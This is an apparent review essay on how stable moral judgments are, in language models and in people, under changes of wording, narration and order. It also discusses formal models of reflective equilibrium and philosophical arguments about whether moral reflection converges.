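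A new narrator arguably changes the evidence too. A first-person account comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, so a careful reader treats the narrator's claim that a friend overreacted as one side's opinion. The same claim in a neutral report sounds like an established fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that rewriting can alter how much intent or agency a reader sees and how distant the people seem. In their printed example, "my ex" and "he" both become "their partner", which removes the other person's gender.

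The third-person version contains the same interested party's claims, reworded by a program, with no new witness. A judge who knew this would give both versions the same verdict. A user who has rewritten a story knows that the facts are the same, but the models saw only the rewritten text, which gave them some reason to trust it more. Whether the changed verdicts are faults depends on whether the standard of correctness should be based on what the user knows or on what the model can see.

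The direction of the flips is a weak test of the charitable reading, that models had been discounting first-person accounts as self-serving. If they had, neutral narration should have cleared the main person more often, but 1,852 flips moved towards blaming them and 1,254 towards clearing them. This is only slight evidence against that reading, because most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, which left more room to move towards blame. The study didn't ask people to judge both versions, which would have been a better test.

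*FRAGILE*, a benchmark of moral, medical and legal decisions, keeps the facts of a case fixed while changing the vividness of the story, the values reflected in its narration, or the period it covers. Models' decisions were highly sensitive to these changes. However, a vivid description of an injury may give the reader a better idea of how bad it was, even when the listed facts stay the same.

This dispute matters less for the question of transfer, because the flips under a new point of view were much more common than the surface edits suggested, whether or not those flips were reasonable. It matters more for whether the flips count as a failure of robustness, since that requires the change in point of view to preserve the content.

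### Verdicts without instructions

The study's highest flip rate, 55%, is also its least reliable, because models that received only the dilemma often gave practical advice and reassurance instead of a judgment. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the classifying model could not identify a verdict in 21.0% of responses.

Even people find it hard to sort advice into five verdicts. Two human coders agreed on 66.1% of the responses they both read (κ = 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In an appendix based on 59 responses, the classifier did worse, agreeing with one coder on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%. It found no verdict in about 40% of responses, while the coders found none in 15–19%. The classifier's usual error rate is probably lower, because the validation sample contained extra ambiguous cases, but some of the 55% must still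 come from its misreading of responses.

When coders judged only whether a response implicated the narrator, they agreed on 88.7% of responses. By this measure, removing the instructions flipped 775 verdicts to clearing the narrator and only 100 to implicating them. Models asked for advice are more lenient than models asked for a verdict, although the exact flip rate is uncertain.

The structured protocols don't have this problem, because the models chose the verdict themselves. All three structured protocols produced the same verdict in 64.8% of unedited cases. The abstract reports only 35.7% agreement across three protocols, but that figure probably counts the unstructured prompt as one of them.

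In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas almost entirely reversed Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences between groups such as the young and the old. They gave the model 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, in which it had to choose who would die. An earlier study had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer.

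The earlier study's program had not spread the groups evenly between the two options, so a preference for a label can look like a preference for a group of people. If one group is usually spared under option 2, a model that tends to choose the label "Case 2" will seem to favor that group. Oh and Demberg found that accuracy stayed high across variations of the prompt on questions without a real dilemma. The label seems to have mattered most when the model had no strong preference based on the content.

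### Reasoning before the verdict

Even reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, change their verdicts in response to differences in presentation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on 1,200 original and edited posts under the three structured protocols, and the models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts.

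The best comparisons use the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without. DeepSeek R1 did so for 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3. The much larger improvement from GPT-4.1 (58.9%) to o3-mini (78.4%) could have other causes, because those models differ in more than reasoning.

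Reasoning models reconsidered their views most often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable. When a model reconsidered under all three protocols, its verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Reconsidering may not have caused the instability, since hard cases probably produce both.

### Studies that found consistent values

Some researchers have found that models answer moral and political questions quite consistently. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. They paraphrased the questions, translated them between four languages, switched between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and asked related questions about the same topic.

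Their measure compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer. It is 0 if those probabilities are the same for every version of a question and about 0.46 if the model switches from a certain "yes" to a certain "no". Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent under all four kinds of change. On the paraphrase and topic tests, the only two given to people, these models were also at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. For example, on related questions about a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29.

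Models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was close to 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, near the maximum, on euthanasia. Models were also somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers, but the difference was much smaller than van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. The tasks differ a good deal, since it is easier to identify support for a policy in a paragraph than to identify a five-way division of blame.

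Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which tested ten models on the 62 propositions of a popular online political quiz. The models often declined to pick an option unless the prompt required it, and the form of that requirement changed how many complied. Rewording the opening question also led to contradictions. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and the small model Mistral 7B did so on 14.

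The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of the ten wordings produced a contradiction, while Moore and colleagues averaged over wordings. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, a surface edit flipped only 7.5% of verdicts, but 41% of dilemmas had at least one flip across the three edits and four models. Röttger and colleagues also ran their paraphrase test on only two older models, and both stayed in the same quadrant of the political map throughout.

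A model that gives every answer a probability of one half gets a perfect score on Moore and colleagues' measure. Low scores therefore show that a model responds to different versions in the same way, not that it holds a firm view. GPT-4 also wrote the paraphrases, and the tests of factual questions suggested that models may find another model's paraphrases easier than those written by people.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

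Rewording a question can also swap what "yes" and "no" recommend. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. As Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 leaned towards "no" whichever option it stood for. People showed no general preference for "no". The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

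Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum. The biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without chatbot training. Moore and colleagues similarly found that the base models they tested were generally more consistent than the fine-tuned versions. The evidence on inaction is narrow because it comes from 13 paired vignettes and a small number of model families, as *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out.

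In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) collected 39,975 decisions from 23 models on 14 high-stakes scenarios. Negated wording caused the most trouble. Some models endorsed an action 80–97% of the time even when asked whether the person should not take it. Step-by-step reasoning helped only in some cases.

Negation avoids much of the argument over narrators, because logic determines which answers are inconsistent. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses negation for this reason, but notes that "she should tell him" and "she should not tell him" can't both be true but can both be false, if telling him is optional. A model therefore contradicts itself if it answers yes to both, but not necessarily if it answers no to both.

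### Newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. Each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both paraphrases in at least nine of ten pairs. Qwen3.5 did so in all ten, with or without its thinking mode.

Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's race, age, occupation or criminal history. DeepSeek V3.1 without thinking was consistent on every pair of paraphrases but changed its verdict within three of these ten sets. With thinking, it changed its verdict within only one set but was inconsistent on one pair of paraphrases. This looks like another difference between families, but with ten items in each it could easily be chance. A set of three also has more opportunities for disagreement than a pair. Some changes of verdict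 may not be faults, since criminal history may be relevant in some dilemmas.

Turning on thinking changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its reason (9% to 19% of scenarios). These models are probably steadier than the ones van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, but the comparison is loose because Madur used short scenarios with two possible verdicts and tested nothing like the point-of-view rewrites.

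### Training that steadied one response and not another

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) made a small model's moral verdicts steadier in one respect by training it on its own judgments. They had the model, Gemma 4 4B, write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and judge which arguments were better. They then tested the trained model on other moral questions. They also tried putting four selected examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it.

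| Measure | Original model | After training | Four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |

Training halved the effect of option order but barely changed the model's tendency to side with the narrator. It also made the model slightly more likely to accept a user's framing. Accuracy on a test of identifying the morals of fables, which has right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

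The four examples almost eliminated the effect of option order and reduced siding with the narrator, but greatly increased acceptance of the user's framing. Random examples also reduced the effect of order, to 4.3%, but left siding with the narrator at 48.8%. All three changes would have looked like improvements in a test that only swapped the options.

Even the trained model's consistency across orderings didn't carry over to another task. When it compared human-written arguments, its preference depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts relies on the most easily available premise, which is often the one in the user's prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private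 reasoning, produced the same split between order and framing, though the researchers ran each version only once.

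## Whether reflection reduces sensitivity: people and formal models

Most tests so far cover single answers. In moral reflection, each judgment can lead a person to revise others, so the process could either reduce or amplify the effect of an arbitrary difference in the wording of the first question. The person might compare cases, notice an inconsistent verdict and correct it. But they might also form a principle based partly on a verdict that was influenced by the order of the questions, then use that principle to decide many other cases.

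### Philosophers and the trolley problem

If practice at reflection reduces such effects, professional philosophers should be less susceptible to them. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced philosophers about as much as other academics. In 2015, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

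The dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, the intervention is diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, it is pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, it is pulling a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

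| Dilemma | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The rating of whichever dilemma came second moved towards the rating of the first, and Switch's rating moved most. As a result, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push did. A plausible explanation is that people were trying to be consistent. A person who has just condemned pushing the hiker sees the similarity to Switch and rates it lower, while a person who starts by accepting Switch is less willing to excuse the push. If so, the desire for consistency, which reflection depends on, also makes the first judgment influence the second.

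Half the participants were asked to reflect on arguments for both sides and on how they might respond to variants or other descriptions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before each question. The median time on the first dilemma doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection changed some judgments, since 39% of this group gave both dilemmas the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the influence of order for either philosophers or non-philosophers.

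The study also tested framing, a change of wording that leaves the facts of a case the same. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers who saw the problem first, 32% chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Again, the instructions to reflect made no detectable difference.

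Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that preferences for the gamble moved closer to 50% when participants had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording. This bears on the suggestion that the two wordings differ in meaning because people read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and likewise read the number who "will die" as a minimum. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if this were so, the wording should have had the same effect on whichever problem came second.

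A null result after a minute and a half of reflection is weak evidence about the effect of months of it. The philosophers' histories are better evidence. About 40% said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the related principle before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise on the topic. Neither group was less sensitive to order. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two dilemmas equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% respectively among the other philosophers. Chance could explain the larger difference among specialists, because only 99 took part and the researchers made many such comparisons, but the results give no sign that specialists are less sensitive to order.

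Later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgments also depended on whether they imagined themselves or someone else in the situation. The effect was about as large as in other people but went in a different direction. Training in philosophy may therefore change how people respond to a perturbation without making them less sensitive to it.

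### How many judgments change

A framing effect can change the average verdict without changing most individual verdicts. Demaree-Cotton (2014) makes this point in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that they do. She says a frame determines a person's verdict if that person would have given an inconsistent verdict had only the frame been different. She estimates how often this happens from the difference between frames in the percentage of people who give a verdict.

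One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment that Haidt and Baron published in 1996, about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read the version with a stranger as the buyer first and the version with a friend last, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. She concludes that order determined this judgment for 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way.

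By the same calculation, order determined whether a participant rated Push and Switch equally in 21% of cases, and wording determined 47% of philosophers' choices in the first disaster problem they saw. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief is not justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%, so the reply is more convincing for the trolley problem than for the disaster problems. However, Demaree-Cotton might not count the disaster problems, because she excludes studies that ask for a choice rather than a moral judgment.

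Her calculation assumes that nobody switches against the trend. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the difference between two groups is only a lower limit on the flip rate. The same cancellation occurred in the language models whose accuracy held steady while their answers changed.

Measuring the flip rate requires giving the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such a study also needs a noise floor, which is how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. Their *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) shows one way to measure it, by asking people about the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart.

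Framing can matter even when it doesn't change a person's verdict, because it also affects how strongly people hold an intuition (*Reliable but not home free?*, 2016). When someone reflects on two conflicting judgments, that strength could determine which one they give up. A test that asks for a single answer and records only the verdict could therefore miss framing's influence on the judgments people hold after reflection.

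The largest analysis of typical effects found a smaller effect than the figures for the disaster problems suggest. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral questions, with 49,564 participants in total. Experiments that gave each version to a different group had an average effect of d = 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. At that size, a person who saw one wording would give a higher rating than a person who saw the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

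Small effects from several families can still add up if they change different judgments. Suppose three manipulations each flip 22% of judgments. If they all flip the same ones, 78% of judgments survive all three. If they act independently, 47% survive, and if they never flip the same judgment, only 34% do. So even if most judgments withstand each manipulation separately, most may not withstand all of them.

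To find out which of these is closest to the truth, a study would have to measure how steady each person is under several families of perturbation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered both trolley and disaster problems, but the published analysis does not report whether those who were steady on one were steady on the other. For order, it could not have measured each person's steadiness, because each participant saw the trolley dilemmas in only one order. The results do show that steadiness depends on the case, since order changed ratings of Switch more than three times as much as ratings of Push.

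### Side-by-side comparison and general principles

Reflection usually involves comparing cases, which itself changes how a judgment is elicited. In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager reports six studies with 719 participants on whether this matters. When people judged two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. The ranking reversed when they judged the acts together. Perhaps the number of lives saved is hard to weigh without something to compare it with. A person who reflects by comparing cases and a person who considers each case alone may start from opposite rankings.

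The next step in reflection is to draw general principles from particular judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. A person who rates Push as worse than Switch has a reason to accept the doctrine. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted it after seeing the dilemmas in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other, which suggests that the order affected their principles as well as their judgments. If so, reflection would be amplifying the effect of order, which could lead it to different endpoints.

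The result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures for philosophers were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, a difference well within chance. The new experiment differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few to tell whether the first finding was a fluke. But philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than doing it impersonally (32% compared with 22%).

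Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes an earlier experiment in which framing did not affect people's views on which features of a situation are morally relevant. General views may therefore be more stable than judgments about particular cases, at least under some manipulations. But people in these experiments give their views on principles only once, a few minutes after judging the cases. None of the experiments follows people as they go back, apply the principles to the cases and revise again.

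### A model of mutual adjustment

Computer models can run that whole process thousands of times. Philosophers call a state in which someone's judgments and principles support each other a reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the idea into a program with four ingredients:

- A fixed pool of sentences about a topic, along with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them.
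- Commitments, which are the sentences that a simulated person, or agent, currently accepts. They may conflict, as long as they don't include both a sentence and its negation.
- A theory, which is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool.
- A score for each combination of commitments and theory.

The score for commitments C and theory T, given starting commitments C₀, is

Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀)

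Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps more of the starting commitments. The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1 and set how much each aim counts when the aims conflict. In the main examples, the weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

The agent first adopts the theory with the highest score for its starting commitments. It then holds that theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest score. It alternates between these two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither step changes anything.

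In one example, sentences 1 and 2 are rival principles and sentences 3 to 7 could be verdicts on cases. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of starting commitments:

| Starting commitments | Principle at the endpoint |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, not 6, 7 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 or 2, depending on a random choice |

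Reflection damps the differences between the first three starts, which all lead to the same endpoint even though the second contains a contradiction (sentence 2 implies that 4 is false) and the third includes a verdict that the agent later drops. The last two starts differ only in the verdict on sentence 6, but that is enough to create a tie between the two principles. If the random choice between them picks principle 2, the agent ends up with the opposite view on sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6 from an agent with principle 1, so a small difference at the start can become a large one at the end.

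Beisbart and colleagues proved that every run stops at a stable point, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. An agent's views would therefore stop changing whatever the starting point, so the fact that they have stopped is not evidence that another agent would end up with the same views.

In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest score available. When the researchers kept the four starts above and varied the weights at random, 88% did. Adjusting one part at a time therefore usually works about as well as searching all the combinations. These figures don't measure agreement between agents, because the score includes faithfulness to the agent's own starting commitments, so the best endpoint for one agent may not be the best for another.

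How much of the starting point survives also depends on the weights. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, discusses the longstanding objection that reflective equilibrium preserves too much of the starting point. In this model, a larger weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative, and the idea of reflective equilibrium doesn't determine what that weight should be.

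### Different starting commitments

Later simulations with the same model measured agreement directly. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, each paired with two random sets of starting commitments. The weights stayed fixed, and the agents didn't interact. The analysis counted only runs that ended in a full equilibrium, which has the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. About half of the sets of starting commitments could reach one.

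Of those starts, 77% led to a single endpoint however the program broke ties. The rest could lead to more than one, so an agent that started again from the same commitments might end up somewhere else. Two agents agreed much less often, sharing an endpoint in only 27% of the 2,444 pairs where each start had exactly one.

Reflection does better by a looser standard, which counts two agents' commitments as compatible if someone could accept all of them without contradiction. 7% of pairs were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible, because any theory covering both agents' commitments was too unsystematic and each agent chose a more systematic one that ruled out the other's. Compared sentence by sentence, agents' commitments were slightly more similar at the end than at the start, but agents who began further apart still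 tended to end further apart.

Another experiment tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different ones. Reflection therefore removed most of the combinations of views, but it didn't settle any question for everyone. In all 30 cases, for every sentence in the pool, at least one endpoint included the sentence and another included its negation.

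These results come from random sentences and random arguments, which could make agreement either easier or harder than in real moral debates. The agents also share more than people do, since both members of a pair know the same arguments and give the three aims the same weights. The weights chosen for the simulations produced many full equilibria. Giving systematicity less weight made compatible endpoints rarer, so part of the agreement comes from a shared preference for systematic theories.

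A further set of simulations varied the arguments but kept the score and the revision rule the same. It was based on Rawls's question of whether people with different moral outlooks could all come to accept the same political conception of justice. Each of the 70,000 runs had 17 sentences: four general moral doctrines, 12 particular judgments and one political conception. The arguments differed in how they logically linked the doctrines to the political conception. The agents started with random particular judgments and revised one sentence at a time, which is closer to what a person could manage.

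On average, agents accepted the political conception in 35% of runs. They accepted it in 75% of runs when all four doctrines implied it, and never when none of the doctrines had any connection with it. The zero follows almost directly from the design, because none of the starting judgments bore on the political conception either. The acceptance rate also doesn't quite measure agreement, since two agents could agree by both leaving the conception out. But the simulations show that the same process of reflection can make a conclusion common or absent, depending on which arguments the agents have available.

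### The same starting point

People usually meet cases one at a time, as the participants in the trolley experiments did, and revise their views without first surveying every relevant claim. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled this process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found that agents can diverge even from the same starting point.

In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision.

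Suppose two agents both have YYYN as their central case and accept any case that differs from it in at most one of the four features. They meet NYYY, which differs in two, so their principles reject it, but both have an intuition that they should accept it. One agent changes its central case to YYYY and the other to NYYN. Each change alters one feature and brings NYYY under the principle. If the next case is YNYY, and neither agent has an intuition about it, the first accepts it because it differs from YYYY in one feature, while the second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three. The agents started with the same principle and had the same intuitions about the same cases in the same order, so they disagree only because they made different arbitrary choices about which feature to change.

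Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with ten agents at a time, who never exchanged views, and counted how many different endpoints they reached. They varied the starting principles, the agents' habits for resolving conflicts, the order of the cases, the share of cases with intuitions, and whether the agents agreed on which features mattered most. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different endpoints. Starting with the same principle reduced that number, but having more intuitions generally made the agents diverge, because each intuition was another chance to meet a conflict and resolve it differently.

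The agents came closest to agreement when they shared a starting principle, a habit for resolving conflicts, a ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases, but even then they were not guaranteed to reach the same endpoint. They diverged more when they considered cases in different orders, which resembles the order effects in philosophers. In the model, the differences persist to the end of reflection, while the human experiments measure them only a few minutes after they arise.

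The model is probably more sensitive to early accidents than people are, because its agents can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Every later change of principle must be consistent with that decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule so that every agent would reach an equilibrium. People can revise an early verdict, as can the agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model. People also argue with one another, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect would bring them to agreement faster.

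Agents in this model can also agree without having reflected successfully. Those with few intuitions tend to agree because they have little to reconcile. Agents who always respond to a conflict by adjusting their tolerance end up with fewer different principles than other agents, but some make the principle so strict that no case satisfies it, not even the central one. Such a principle is perfectly stable and easy to share because it rules out every case. Judging reflection only by the number of different endpoints would count this as a success.

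### Coherence among a language model's own answers

A language model can also revise its answers in light of one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that starts with a set of questions and an answer to each. The procedure repeatedly picks a question, discards its answer and has the model generate a new one given all the other current answers. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the procedure comes to favour coherent sets of answers, meaning those in which the model assigns each answer a high probability given the rest.

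This differs from the model of Beisbart and colleagues, where the score always rewards staying close to the starting commitments. The sets of answers that this procedure favours in the long run depend on the trained model, not on the first answers. Agreement between two long runs from different first answers would therefore be unsurprising, and would mostly reflect the use of the same trained model to define coherence in both. Two models with different training could each settle on stable answers and still disagree with each other.

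The proof also assumes that the order in which the model reads its earlier answers doesn't matter. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true when the answers are part of a prompt, because the model has to read them in some sequence. The theory may therefore not hold for a model whose verdicts depend on that order. In preliminary experiments, they found that measures of coherence were a better guide to truthfulness than another language model's judgment, but that comparison needs questions with known answers, which moral dilemmas don't have.

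## From stable results under one family to claims that moral reflection converges

Claims that moral reflection converges differ in whose reflection they cover and how closely the final views must agree. Evidence that supports a modest claim may be far too weak to support a demanding one.

### Fully rational agents

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), the philosopher Michael Smith reconsiders a very demanding version of the claim that moral reflection converges, which he had defended thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem*. On his original theory, something is desirable in itself if and only if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism. Ignorance, error and incoherence all leave a person open to such criticism.

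Smith required convergence among all possible beings whose desires survive criticism, because agreement among all actual people wouldn't be enough. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be an accident of who happens to exist, and if it settled the moral facts, those facts would have been different for a population with some other single desire.

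Sobel (1999) pointed out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that convergence could mean several things. Rational agents might agree about what each of them has reason to do while wanting very different things, but Smith meant that their desires themselves would match. The match can also be more or less detailed, since two people may both want to hear music, or both want to hear the same album very loud. Perhaps all rational agents want to avoid mistakes, but agreement that general wouldn't settle any moral question.

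Smith's theory allows for differences of taste. A person who prefers wine can agree that anyone who prefers beer has a reason to order beer, because the preference is part of the drinker's circumstances. Sobel replies that the agents would still have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes. Some people, for example, treat dressing well as a personal ideal and want to do it even if they stop caring about clothes.

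Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed, because of a problem that Kelly and McGrath raised in 2010. He illustrates it with two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon adopts a theory based on duties and mutual agreement. Showing that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner requires an account of which premises are credible, and that account can't assume what ideal reasoners would conclude. In his 1994 book, Smith tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he couldn't define either fault without making that assumption. His new argument starts from what it is to be an agent and doesn't depend on finding that people agree after reflection.

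Other moral realists do not need convergence, because they can hold that even ideal reasoners might miss some moral facts. Smith recognises this position but rejects it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of finding out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed together for longer. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. Harder cases require predicting how Fred would change over years of learning and argument.

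A prediction of what Fred would end up wanting may have a large spread, meaning that several answers are plausible. It may be muddled, if he would be unhappy with every outcome. It may also be so distant that the present Fred could not understand it. Extrapolating further can reduce the spread or increase it. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia after becoming a nicer person. But if people are undecided about what kind of person to become, that uncertainty can affect millions of later decisions.

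The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and are neither muddled nor widely spread. It would need more agreement to steer the world towards a particular future than to prevent one. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer or shut down.

Yudkowsky allowed that humanity's reflection might settle on different results under different reasonable definitions of extrapolation, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect humanity's future. But his proposal still needs a way to tell where the extrapolation converges. If the AI compared only extrapolations in which people heard the same arguments in different orders, it might find close agreement and act, even though different conversation partners would have led people to another conclusion.

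### Doubts about a single endpoint

Some philosophers expect agents to differ in their values even after perfect reflection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that evolution strongly shaped what people value. She uses this to argue against evaluative truths that are independent of anyone's attitudes, but it also affects how to interpret evidence of convergence. People who disagree about euthanasia still share many evolved attitudes, such as concern for their own children. If they agree after reflection, the agreement may come from these shared attitudes. In later work, Street denies that practical reasoning by itself commits anyone to much in particular. On that view, a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing others above all else need not have made any mistake.

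Another doubt is about the procedure for reflection. Suppose that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would want. Someone then has to decide how long this version reflects, what it reads first and how it weighs a simple principle against a strong intuition. Letting the person choose doesn't settle this, because people are often undecided about these things too. Asking whether the idealised version approves of the procedure doesn't help either, because a procedure that turned people into fanatics could easily produce fanatics who approved of it.

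Partial convergence may still be useful. Possible idealised versions of a person might disagree about how many people there should be but all reject pointless cruelty.

### Where the argument needs support

An argument from a robustness test to a claim of convergence can run as follows:

1. When researchers changed the starting points within family A, reflection reached the same endpoint.
2. The changes in A are representative of slight changes.
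3. Reflection would therefore reach the same endpoint under slight changes generally.

A study that tests only family A can measure whether the endpoints agree within A. Concluding from this that moral reflection converges also requires assuming that A is representative, which the study can't establish without testing other families.

The word "slight" makes this harder to see. If it means that a change looks small to a person, then salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise are both slight changes to a photograph, yet a network trained on one failed on the other. If it means that a change shouldn't affect the endpoint of good reflection, then nobody can identify slight changes without already knowing something about that endpoint, which is close to the circularity in Smith's argument.

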